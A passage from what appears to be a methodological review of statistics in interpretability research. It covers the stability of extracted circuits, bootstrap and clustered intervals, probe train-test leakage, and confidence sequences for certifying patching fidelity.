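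A cut-off rule behaves differently, because the original scores already contain sampling error and the bootstrap adds more. If two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit and their true scores differ by twice the standard error of the difference, two fresh samples select different edges about 4% of the time, and two bootstrap samples from one dataset do so about 11% of the time. If the true scores are equal, fresh samples select different edges 50% of the time but bootstrap samples only 33%, because both bootstrap samples tend to select the edge that scored higher in the original data. The bootstrap can therefore make a circuit look either less or more stable than it is, even when its standard errors for the scores are accurate.

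Dataset size could also explain part of the gap. Méloux and colleagues don't state the sizes, but if the fresh datasets were larger than the original ones, their scores would have smaller errors and their circuits would overlap more. When a program can generate prompts, the overlap between fresh datasets of the same size is the better measure, because it directly shows whether another researcher with new data would find the same circuit.

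### Method settings and added noise

The choice of method changed the circuits at least as much as resampling did. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and ablation type on Llama Instruct, using a fixed dataset for each task, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than, 0.071 on IOI and 0.531 on agreement. They ran similar comparisons on the other two models.

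The sizes of the circuits help to explain these figures. Together with the Jaccard index, they determine how many edges two circuits share:

| Comparison with the median circuit | Edges | Edges in median circuit | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct, median score over prompts | 10 | 28 | 0.086 | 3 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct, summed scores with counterfactual patching | 16 | 28 | 0.571 | 16 |
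| IOI, Llama Instruct, gradients at the two endpoints only | 9 | 6 | 0.071 | 1 |
| IOI, Llama, gradients at the two endpoints only | 448 | 7 | 0.016 | 7 |

The circuit with the lowest index in this table contains all seven edges of the median circuit, so the two methods differ only in how many edges they include. By contrast, the nine-edge and six-edge circuits for Llama Instruct consist of different edges.

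Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, even though the circuits overlapped little. The IOI circuits for Llama Instruct had errors of 0.69 to 0.82, so they failed to reproduce the model's prediction on most prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence of how stable a working circuit would be. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits varied less. Three combinations gave the same 20-edge circuit, although another combination's circuit shared only one edge with it.

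Méloux and colleagues also replaced the usual counterfactuals with noise added to the token embeddings, the input vectors that represent words. They varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. Overlap generally fell and error rose as the noise grew, but above an amplitude of 0.5 the circuits became more stable again while performing poorly. A method can therefore return the same bad circuit every time, so stability alone is not evidence that a circuit is right.

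The relative variation in overlap and error peaked at a noise amplitude near 0.2, where the average error was still fairly low. Méloux and colleagues suggest this amplitude as a starting point for stress tests of GPT-2 small. The value has no obvious equivalent in models with embeddings of a different scale. Changing the amplitude also changes the intervention, so the test mixes instability with real differences in what the experiment estimates.

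### A threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 as a guideline for a stable circuit. For two circuits of K edges that share m of them, the index is

m/(2K − m)

Two ten-edge circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 if they share nine edges and 0.67 if they share eight, with no possible values in between. Two circuits of equal size with nine or fewer edges can exceed 0.8 only if they are identical, but two 1,000-edge circuits can exceed it even if each contains 111 edges that the other lacks.

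Two circuits of different sizes cannot reach a Jaccard index of 1. The 16-edge circuit in the table above could have scored at most 0.571 against the 28-edge one. The index expected by chance also depends on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a random share f of the model's edges, their index is about f/(2 − f), which is practically zero for 20 edges in GPT-2 small but 0.18 for circuits that keep 31% of a model's edges.

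A single threshold is therefore stricter for some circuits than for others. It is more informative to report the index with the circuit sizes, the number of shared edges and the value expected by chance. The guideline is also strict compared with the experiments above, where only three of the eight combinations exceeded 0.8 on fresh datasets, and one of those was the single-edge circuit.

### Different edges with the same function

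Low overlap matters less if the different circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model must then produce the target.

They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the models' training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They made three independent datasets for each condition and extracted one circuit per dataset from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output without it stays close enough to the full model's.

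They then ran each circuit on test prompts from another dataset of the same band. The accuracy ratio in the table compares the circuit's accuracy on those prompts with its accuracy on test prompts from its own dataset.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
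| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

All five models would fail the 0.8 guideline, but their circuits worked equally well on new datasets. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that interpretation by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges that appeared in only one. The added edges raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. Most were unstable, with 87–93% appearing in only one of the three datasets. When EAP-IG ranked these condition-specific edges, 59–84% fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, while the shared edges ranked well above it. This is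 consistent with edges crowding near the cut-off.

The edges common to all five conditions alone retained 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The models apparently have several routes for the same computation, and ACDC keeps different ones on different data.

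To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211. Edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found broad transfer between frequency bands.

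This is good evidence that different edge sets can support the same behaviour, but it doesn't rule out differences between the bands. Edges specific to a band helped that band more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampling ablation because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, where an advantage would be hard to see. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, though it was not statistically significant.

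Equal accuracy may be enough to support the claim that a model copies rare and common words in the same way, but it doesn't show that a particular edge is necessary, since another circuit may work without that edge.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that examples within one task can rely on different computations, which the usual methods merge into a single circuit. The IOI circuits that differed by name order may be an example. If the mixture of examples changes from sample to sample, the selection of edges near the cut-off will change too. Testing circuits on another random sample wouldn't reveal the different computations, because both samples contain the same types of example. To detect them, researchers have to extract a circuit for each type and test it on the other types.

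### Steadier selection

One remedy is to remove unreliable edges before building the circuit. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry in a competition for circuit-finding methods, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples. Among edges with non-negligible mean scores, 9.1% had scores that changed sign between samples in GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% did in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The team then drew ten bootstrap samples and kept an edge only if a confidence interval for its score lay clearly on one side of zero.

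On validation data, this filter improved the circuits' task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them it made the circuits match the full model's behaviour less closely. Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure whether the filter made circuits overlap more, so its effect on stability is unknown.

Their interval is also too narrow. The standard deviation of bootstrap averages already estimates the standard error, but they divide it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. With ten bootstrap samples, a nominal 95% interval contains the true score less than half the time. Drawing more would shrink the interval towards zero width, and almost every edge would pass. Removing the division would fix this, although ten bootstrap samples give only a rough standard error.

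Combining methods can reduce errors specific to one method. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), an entry that averaged the scores of four methods beat EAP-IG on task performance in all three settings it covered, but the competition did not score stability.

A second approach is to repeat the whole search and keep the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions on independent datasets and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rerun the search on many random subsamples of one dataset. They include an edge if nearly all runs include it, exclude it if nearly all runs exclude it, and otherwise make no decision. Their GPT-2 circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy.

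The method also guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that these decisions would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. By Anani and colleagues' formula, protection against even five added, removed or replaced prompts requires each subsample to omit, on average, more than 87% of the data. A new sample replaces every prompt, which is far more change than the guarantee covers.

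Researchers can also measure overlap in a way that depends less on weak edges. A weighted Jaccard index gives each edge its absolute score as a weight, or zero if the edge is outside the circuit:

Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

Here w and w′ are an edge's weights in the two circuits, and the sums run over all edges. Suppose two ten-edge circuits share eight edges with weights of 0.2, and each has two unshared edges with weights of 0.01. The ordinary index is 0.67 and the weighted one is 0.98. The weighted index shows that the circuits agree on the large effects, but any bias in the scores also biases it, and it can hide the loss of a weak edge that the circuit needs.

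Inclusion frequencies give the most detail. An edge's inclusion frequency is the share of repeated searches that select it. If p is the frequency of each edge and the circuits are independent draws of similar size, the mean Jaccard index is roughly

Σp² / (2Σp − Σp²)

An index of 0.82 could come from eight edges that always appear and four that each appear half the time, or from 11 edges that each appear 90% of the time. Only the edge frequencies distinguish these cases, and in the first case they identify which four edges are in doubt.

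Méloux and colleagues report such frequencies for 330 circuits found in GPT-2 small by varying the data and the method together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 were in at least 30%. The paper says that seven edges were above 80%, but its list of the most frequent edges shows only four. The most frequent edge, at 91.5%, runs from the MLP in the eleventh layer to the output. Because the circuits came from different settings, a frequency of 50% could mean that an edge is unstable under every setting, or that half the settings always select it and the rest never do. Separate frequencies for each setting would distinguish these cases.

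Frequencies can also mislead when edges substitute for one another. If three edges perform the same function and each search keeps one of them at random, each edge appears in about 33% of the circuits. A majority vote would discard all three, even though every circuit contained one. Researchers can detect this by checking which edges rarely appear together and by testing the combined circuit's faithfulness after the vote.

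## Bootstrap intervals and the choice of independent unit

Researchers can rerun a circuit search on resampled prompts to test a list of edges at once, but more often they resample to put an interval around a single number, such as the mean effect of patching one head. The bootstrap doesn't require a formula for the standard error here, but the researcher still has to decide which observations are independent. A mistake in that decision can distort the interval far more than the choice between a bootstrap and a formula.

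### The procedure for a mean patching effect

Suppose a researcher has patched one head on n prompt pairs and saved the n changes in logit difference. The bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Draw n of the saved scores at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the drawn scores.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are 10,000 averages.
4. Sort the averages and drop the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining range is the 95% percentile interval.

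Resampling doesn't require running the model again. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error. The averages centre on the observed mean, not the true one, so drawing more of them reduces the randomness added by resampling but doesn't improve the estimate. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 1,000 resamples for rough work and 10,000 when accuracy matters. Some early circuit research used far fewer. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran each evaluation 50 times on samples of 500 images of handwritten digits. With 50 resamples, each limit of a percentile interval would depend on the one or two most extreme values.

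The alternative to a bootstrap interval is the normal-theory interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the average follows a bell curve over repeated samples. For 200 independent scores with a mean of −1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.50, it runs from −1.07 to −0.93, and the bootstrap would give almost the same limits. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages of many scores. The bootstrap is more useful for medians, ratios of averages and other statistics whose standard errors have awkward formulas. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a study of how faithfully models explain their own answers, uses the bootstrap because some of its measures are correlations.

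The two intervals also differ when a few prompts have very large effects. A correct interval then extends further towards the long tail, because the sample may have missed some of the extreme prompts. The normal-theory interval is symmetric, and according to Hesterberg the percentile interval has only about a third of the correct asymmetry. A variant called the bootstrap t does better. For each resample, it subtracts the observed mean from the resample's mean and divides the result by the resample's own standard error. The percentiles of those ratios then replace the 1.96 in the usual formula.

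### Small samples, maxima and ratios

The percentile bootstrap interval can be much too narrow on small samples, as the eight logit differences in the TransformerLens notebook show. Averaging them within the four sentence pairs gives 3.27, 3.26, 3.50 and 4.19. Bootstrapping these four averages gives an interval from 3.26 to 3.96. The t interval, which replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier for small samples, runs from 2.86 to 4.25 and is twice as wide.

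There are two reasons for the difference. Bootstrap standard errors for a mean are too small by a factor of √((n−1)/n), and the percentile interval makes no allowance for error in the estimated standard deviation. Hesterberg calculates the combined effect for bell-shaped data:

| Independent observations | Width relative to the t interval | Actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
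| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% |
| 80 | 98% | 94% |

A simple correction is to use more extreme percentiles. With ten observations, for example, Hesterberg would take the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

Bootstrap intervals need more care when each score can only be right or wrong. If a circuit and the full model agree on all 20 test prompts, every resample also shows perfect agreement, and the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that normal-theory and bootstrap intervals both contained the true accuracy too rarely, while Wilson intervals did much better. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal-theory intervals contained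 the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The bootstrap fails for the largest per-prompt effect, however many prompts there are. No resample can contain an effect larger than the observed maximum, and about 63% of resamples contain that maximum. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the bootstrap distribution does not converge to the correct distribution.

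The largest average over many heads needs separate treatment. *Slightly Conservative Bootstrap for Maxima of Sums* (Deng, 2020) shows that the bootstrap can approximate the largest error among many averages, even when the averages far outnumber the observations. A researcher can use it to build intervals that cover all heads at once. Bootstrapping the highest score directly is unsafe, because selecting the highest score again in each resample adds to the upward bias from selecting it in the original data. If ten heads all have a true effect of 0.50, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.58 on average, and the highest average in a resample will be about 0.61.

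Weak contrasts magnify errors in recovery and faithfulness scores, and they also make bootstrap intervals for these scores unreliable. If the average contrast is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, about 2% of resamples will have a negative contrast, which reverses the sign of the ratio. Another 4% will have a contrast between 0 and 0.05, which makes the ratio at least four times as large as it would be at 0.2 with the same numerator.

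*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) finds that normal-theory intervals for ratios can fall well short of their stated coverage in such cases. It also proves that the percentile bootstrap remains valid in large samples under some conditions where the denominator shrinks towards zero, but this gives limited assurance for a study with 50 prompts. *Ratios* (2007) suggests checking whether the denominator's own interval includes zero. If it does, the data can't rule out arbitrarily large ratios, so a valid interval for the ratio is unbounded.

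### Tokens of one response and prompts from one template

All of these procedures treat the saved scores as independent, meaning that knowing one score doesn't help predict the error in another. Tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, are rarely independent within a response. They share a question, a topic and a style, and each activation also carries information from earlier tokens.

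*Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a 2025 forum post by Paul Bogdan, reports a measurement of how strong this similarity is. Bogdan took the residual stream at layer 10 for every token in a small reasoning model's responses to 50 exam questions, more than 10,000 tokens in all, and trained a classifier to predict which response each token came from. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data after training on the rest, a simple logistic regression was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Bogdan worried that such a high figure might be an error, but a different kind of classifier still reached 65%.

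The choice of independent unit matters for probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Suppose a probe tries to predict from each token whether the final answer will be correct. Every token in a response has the same label, so a probe that recognises the response can score well on held-out tokens from the same response by reusing the label it saw in training, without detecting anything about correctness.

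Prompts from the same template are not independent. A set of 1,000 prompts generated from the 15 IOI templates contains only 15 wordings. If one wording happens to produce unusually large patching effects, it will do so in about 67 prompts.

The right unit to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is only about those 15 templates, the wordings are fixed, and the researcher can resample prompts within each template. If it is about sentences of this kind in general, the templates are themselves a sample, and the researcher should resample whole templates. Hesterberg's rule is to resample the same way the original data were drawn. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a similar conclusion from econometrics that the right grouping depends on how a study samples its units and assigns its treatments, not on correlation alone.

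*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* reports a replication on 24 new IOI prompts from eight templates, where the results met both preset criteria in every template. Reporting by template is more informative about new wordings than a single figure for all 24 prompts.

### How much information a group carries

A design effect shows how much grouping increases the variance of an average. Suppose there are k groups with m scores each, and σ² is the total variance of a score. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, the share of that variance that lies between groups. Then

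Var(mean) = σ²/(km) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. This is the earlier formula for prompts and donors in another form, with ρσ² as the variance between prompts and (1 − ρ)σ² as the variance between donors. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

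If 10,000 tokens come from 50 responses of 200 tokens each, and the within-response correlation ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5, or 100.5. The tokens then carry as much information about the mean as about 100 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is too small by a factor of about ten. An effect that appears to be ten standard errors from zero is only about one standard error away, a difference that chance alone would often produce.

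Longer responses would barely increase the effective sample size, which approaches k/ρ, or 100 here, as m grows. Doubling the number of responses would double it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same kind of limit when language models judged each item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

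The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and researchers should estimate ρ for the quantity they are averaging. Bogdan's classifier could use every dimension of the residual stream, so we can't infer the correlation of any single score from its accuracy. If ρ were 0.05, the 10,000 tokens would be equivalent to 913 independent ones. Correlation can also be negative. In the TransformerLens notebook, prompts with high scores tend to have partners with low ones, which gives a ρ of about −0.8 and a design effect of 0.2, so averaging within pairs made the standard error smaller.

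Published values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines which people language models name in their answers, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures how much Google's Gemini models flatter users, and *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on maintenance questions generated from rules.

| Study | Grouping | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 answers to 120 prompts | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 |
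| *The Granularity Gap* | 8,830 answers to 350 prompts | 0.17 | 5.2 | about 1,716 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | about 45 questions per rule | 0.87–0.91 | about 40 | 127–133 |

*The Granularity Gap* originally treated its answers as independent, which made its intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. Its main effects were large enough to keep the same direction when analyzed by prompt. None of these studies measured patching effects, so their correlations are only a rough guide for interpretability research. In interpretability, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates that treating every row of one of its measurements as independent would inflate the sample size more than a hundredfold.

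### Analysing the data by unit

The simplest remedy is to average within each unit and analyse the averages. With 50 responses, this gives 50 numbers, and the usual formula for the standard error applies. Averaging first also weights every response equally, whereas pooling all tokens gives long responses more influence, so the researcher has to decide which average the claim is about.

Bogdan and his co-authors used this approach to compare two ways of measuring how sentences in a chain of thought affect one another. Each of their 20 responses gave two matrices with 1,000 to 40,000 entries. Pooling the entries would have produced a tiny p-value for almost any correlation, so they calculated one correlation per response. Eighteen of the 20 were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 18 or more would be positive about 0.02% of the time. Eleven or more would be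 positive 41% of the time, but pooling the entries could make even that result look highly significant.

A cluster bootstrap works for statistics that don't reduce to one number per unit. It draws units with replacement, keeps every observation from each drawn unit, and recomputes the statistic. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses this method for activation patching at groups of token positions, resampling the source prompts 1,000 times.

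The choice of resampling unit can have a modest effect on the intervals. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models on their research proposals, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups. Resampling groups instead of comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27%, and the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. In *Who Gets Named*, intervals from resampling answers were about a third too narrow.

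Neither remedy works well with very few units. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8–12% of the time. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. A study with 15 templates should at least average by template and use the t multiplier for 15 observations (2.14), though writing more templates would be better.

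For probes, the equivalent remedy is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all the data from one unit, such as a response, in the same fold. The probe is then never tested on tokens from a response it was trained on. Bogdan points out that this corrects the evaluation but not the training, because the probe can still learn quirks of individual responses. When he had this problem in his own work, he kept one data point per response and discarded the rest.

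Leaks between training and test data can raise or lower a probe's measured accuracy. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a probe seemed to predict which of two replies people preferred with 84.5% accuracy. The data contained each pair in both orders, so the probe could learn the answer from one copy in the training set and apply it to the other in the test set. With both copies on the same side of the split, accuracy was between 56.5% and 61.5%, depending on other settings. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), near-identical examples had opposite labels. A random split gave 24% accuracy, well below chance, because the probe gave each test example the label of its near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping near-identical examples on the same side of the split gave 56%.

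Sometimes the split makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in worked solutions, with several variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the probes' scores by at most 0.003, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check takes little work, and a result like this rules out the serious objection that the scores were inflated by having variants of the same problem in both the training and test data.

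### A worked case

Li and colleagues follow most of this advice in their study of symbol proportions in Pythia-410M. Their unit is a matched pair of inputs, one with 50 copies of a symbol and the other with 150. They draw 1,000 cluster bootstrap samples of these pairs and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval's endpoints. Each sample uses the same pairs for the ordinary, ablated and patched runs, which preserves the precision of a paired comparison.

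They also report only point estimates for the three designs with a fixed symbol order. In those designs, the 96 evaluation rows for each proportion are copies of one prompt, so resampling them would give an interval of zero width. They compare their search method, which tests heads jointly, with a simple ranking of individual heads. In the design with random orders, with eight heads each, the joint search scored 0.039 higher on their combined measure of removal and recovery, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.065. The differences in the other designs were 0.006, 0.030 and 0.031, without intervals.

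When an intervention inserts randomly drawn activations, they repeat it 12 times and average the outputs for each input before calculating the main score. They report the spread across repetitions separately, which is sensible because extra repetitions provide no information about new prompts.

Their treatment of ratios is more debatable. For normalised scores, they keep only bootstrap samples in which the contrast is at least 0.01. They also calculate a transfer ratio, which compares heads selected on symbols with heads selected on ordinary sentences. They withhold its interval if the denominator is too small in more than 5% of the bootstrap samples. In GPT-2, this rule removed the intervals for three of the nine ratios they could calculate. It prevents absurd intervals, but the stated 95% then applies only to cases that passed the filter. *Ratios* describes this problem.

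The intervals also leave out several sources of variation. Li and colleagues hold the selected heads and the donor activations fixed in every bootstrap sample, so the intervals don't show how the results would vary with other heads or donors. The intervals cover only one trained model and one prompt format. For the sentence task, Li and colleagues selected heads using a single seed and gave no intervals for the averages for each model.

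### Fixed components or a fresh search

Holding the heads fixed is legitimate if the claim is about those heads. The interval then estimates their mean effect over new prompts, provided that the researcher selected the heads on different prompts. Li and colleagues used separate batches for selection and evaluation. Using the same prompts for both biases the estimate towards larger effects, and the bootstrap reproduces that bias.

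A claim about the search method, or about how strong an effect another researcher would find, needs a wider interval. The variance splits in the same way as it did for types of prompt:

total variance = average variance with the components fixed + variance between the effects of the components selected

Suppose the standard error is 0.03 when the heads are held fixed, and the true effects of the head sets selected from different samples have a standard deviation of 0.04. The total standard error is then 0.05. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the variation from selecting heads isn't negligible. In an earlier, lower-precision version of the experiment, they repeated the search on three sets of shuffled prompts, and the two least similar head sets had a Jaccard index of only 5/9, although different heads can have similar effects.

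To estimate the total uncertainty, a researcher has to repeat every step that depends on the data, including the initial ranking, the search, the stopping rule and the evaluation. This takes much more computation than an interval with fixed heads, which can reuse saved outputs. Each of Li and colleagues' searches screens 192 single heads and then tests about 510 larger sets, so a thousand repetitions would mean about 700,000 candidate sets. They did repeat the whole search 99 times for a permutation test, so a smaller number of repetitions was feasible.

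In a whole-pipeline bootstrap, copies of one prompt can land in both the selection and evaluation sets if the researcher resamples the prompts before splitting them. Splitting the prompts first and resampling within each set avoids this leak. But the bootstrap can still misstate how much the selection varies, as it can for circuits, so fresh prompts and donors are better where a program can generate them.

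## Intervals that stay valid when results are monitored

Normal-theory and bootstrap intervals assume that the researcher chose the number of prompts before seeing any results. If the researcher instead watches the average during a run, stopping if the answer looks clear and adding prompts if it doesn't, a nominal 95% interval misses the true value more than 5% of the time.

### Why repeated checks cause false positives

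Suppose a head has no average effect. A researcher patches it on 1,000 prompts, calculates a 95% interval after every 100, and stops as soon as an interval excludes zero. Each check has a 5% chance of excluding zero by luck. The chance of at least one false positive would be 40% if the ten checks used separate data, but it is lower because later checks reuse the earlier prompts. The statistician Klim McPherson published the figure for clinical trials in 1974, showing that ten unadjusted checks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

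Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a researcher who keeps adding prompts and checking the p-value until it is significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis. The average approaches the true value as prompts accumulate, but its distance from that value, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually passes any fixed limit. Stopping on a good result also biases the reported average upwards, because the run tends to end when the average is unusually high.

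McPherson's remedy was to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold. With ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. This makes the intervals about 30% wider, which is a modest increase for a researcher who can keep to the schedule, but an eleventh check would push the overall rate above 5%.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence removes the need for a schedule. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each sample size, with a guarantee that covers all of them together:

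P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the true value and δ is the permitted error rate, such as 0.05. An ordinary interval has this guarantee only for one n chosen beforehand. With δ = 0.05, a confidence sequence has a 95% probability of containing θ at every n simultaneously, so the guarantee holds at whatever n the researcher decides to stop, for any reason.

Intervals that stay valid under monitoring have to be wider than ordinary ones. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that the extra width can be small. One of their constructions was at most twice as wide as the ordinary interval across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

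### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), applies confidence sequences to patching and ablation experiments. The researcher begins by declaring three things:

1. A score Y between 0 and 1 that each run of the experiment produces.
2. An input distribution D, from which the prompts or images come.
3. An intervention distribution Π, the rule that selects what to change inside the model. If the claim is about one fixed circuit, Π always selects that circuit.

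The estimand is then the mean score over both distributions:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π

If the claim is that some heads support a behaviour, Y can be the recovery score of a patched run. If the claim is that a simplified network behaves like the original, Y can be 1 when the two networks disagree after the same intervention and 0 otherwise, so fidelity is 1 − θ.

The simplest interval in CIF comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the scores. For a sample size fixed in advance, its half-width is

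√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

so a half-width of ε requires n ≥ log(2/δ)/(2ε²). An interval of ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs. No assumption about bell curves is involved, and the guarantee holds in small samples too.

Asiaee allows monitoring by dividing the permitted error probability δ among all possible sample sizes. The interval at sample size n uses δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ, so the chance that even one interval misses the true value is at most δ. After 2,000 runs the half-width is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the fixed-sample version, and reaching ±0.05 takes 4,172 runs instead of 738.

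Much of that increase is avoidable. Adding up the error chances counts a mistake after 1,000 runs and a mistake after 1,001 separately, although the two averages are nearly identical. For scores between 0 and 1, a formula from Howard and colleagues gives a half-width of 0.046 after 2,000 runs. They recommend tighter numerical methods when a simple formula isn't essential.

### Betting intervals

Hoeffding intervals are also much too wide when the scores vary little. They allow for as much variation as the range permits, as if half the scores were 0 and half were 1, even when nearly all of them lie close to 0.97.

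Betting intervals adapt to the observed spread. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe them as a set of games, one for each candidate value m of the true mean. A player starts each game with one unit of money and bets, before seeing each new score, on whether it will be above or below m. After n scores the player's wealth is

Kₙ(m) = ∏ (1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m))

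where the product runs over the scores so far and λₜ is the size and direction of the bet. If the true mean is m, the game is fair, and the probability that the player's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The interval therefore drops every m at which the wealth has reached 1/δ, or 20 for 95% confidence. Values of m far from the truth are easy to bet against, and they drop out quickly when the scores vary little.

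To certify that a simplified network's fidelity to the original is above 0.90, the researcher has to rule out a disagreement rate of 0.10. Asiaee limits λ to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the two networks never disagree, each run at the largest bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05, so the wealth passes 20 after 62 runs. The reported number is 64 because the bets start at zero and take a few runs to build up. The time-uniform Hoeffding interval needs 889 runs for the same claim.

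### Simplified digit classifiers

Asiaee first applied CIF to a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Several methods were used to shrink its second hidden layer, which had 512 units. Each trial paired an image with a donor image, and each remaining unit's activation was replaced, with probability p, by its value on the donor image. The same replacements were made in the original and simplified networks, and the score recorded whether their predictions disagreed.

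| Method, keeping 256 units | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Runs to certify above 0.90 at p = 0.1, Hoeffding | Same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units using fitted formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

At p = 0.5, no simplified network came near 0.90. A fourth method, which set units to zero, had a fidelity of about 0.10 at both swap probabilities where Asiaee reports it in detail.

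In one comparison, the conclusion depended on the choice of interval. With p = 0.5, merging units and removing them at random differed by 0.033 on the same trials. The Hoeffding interval for that difference had a half-width of 0.067 and the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

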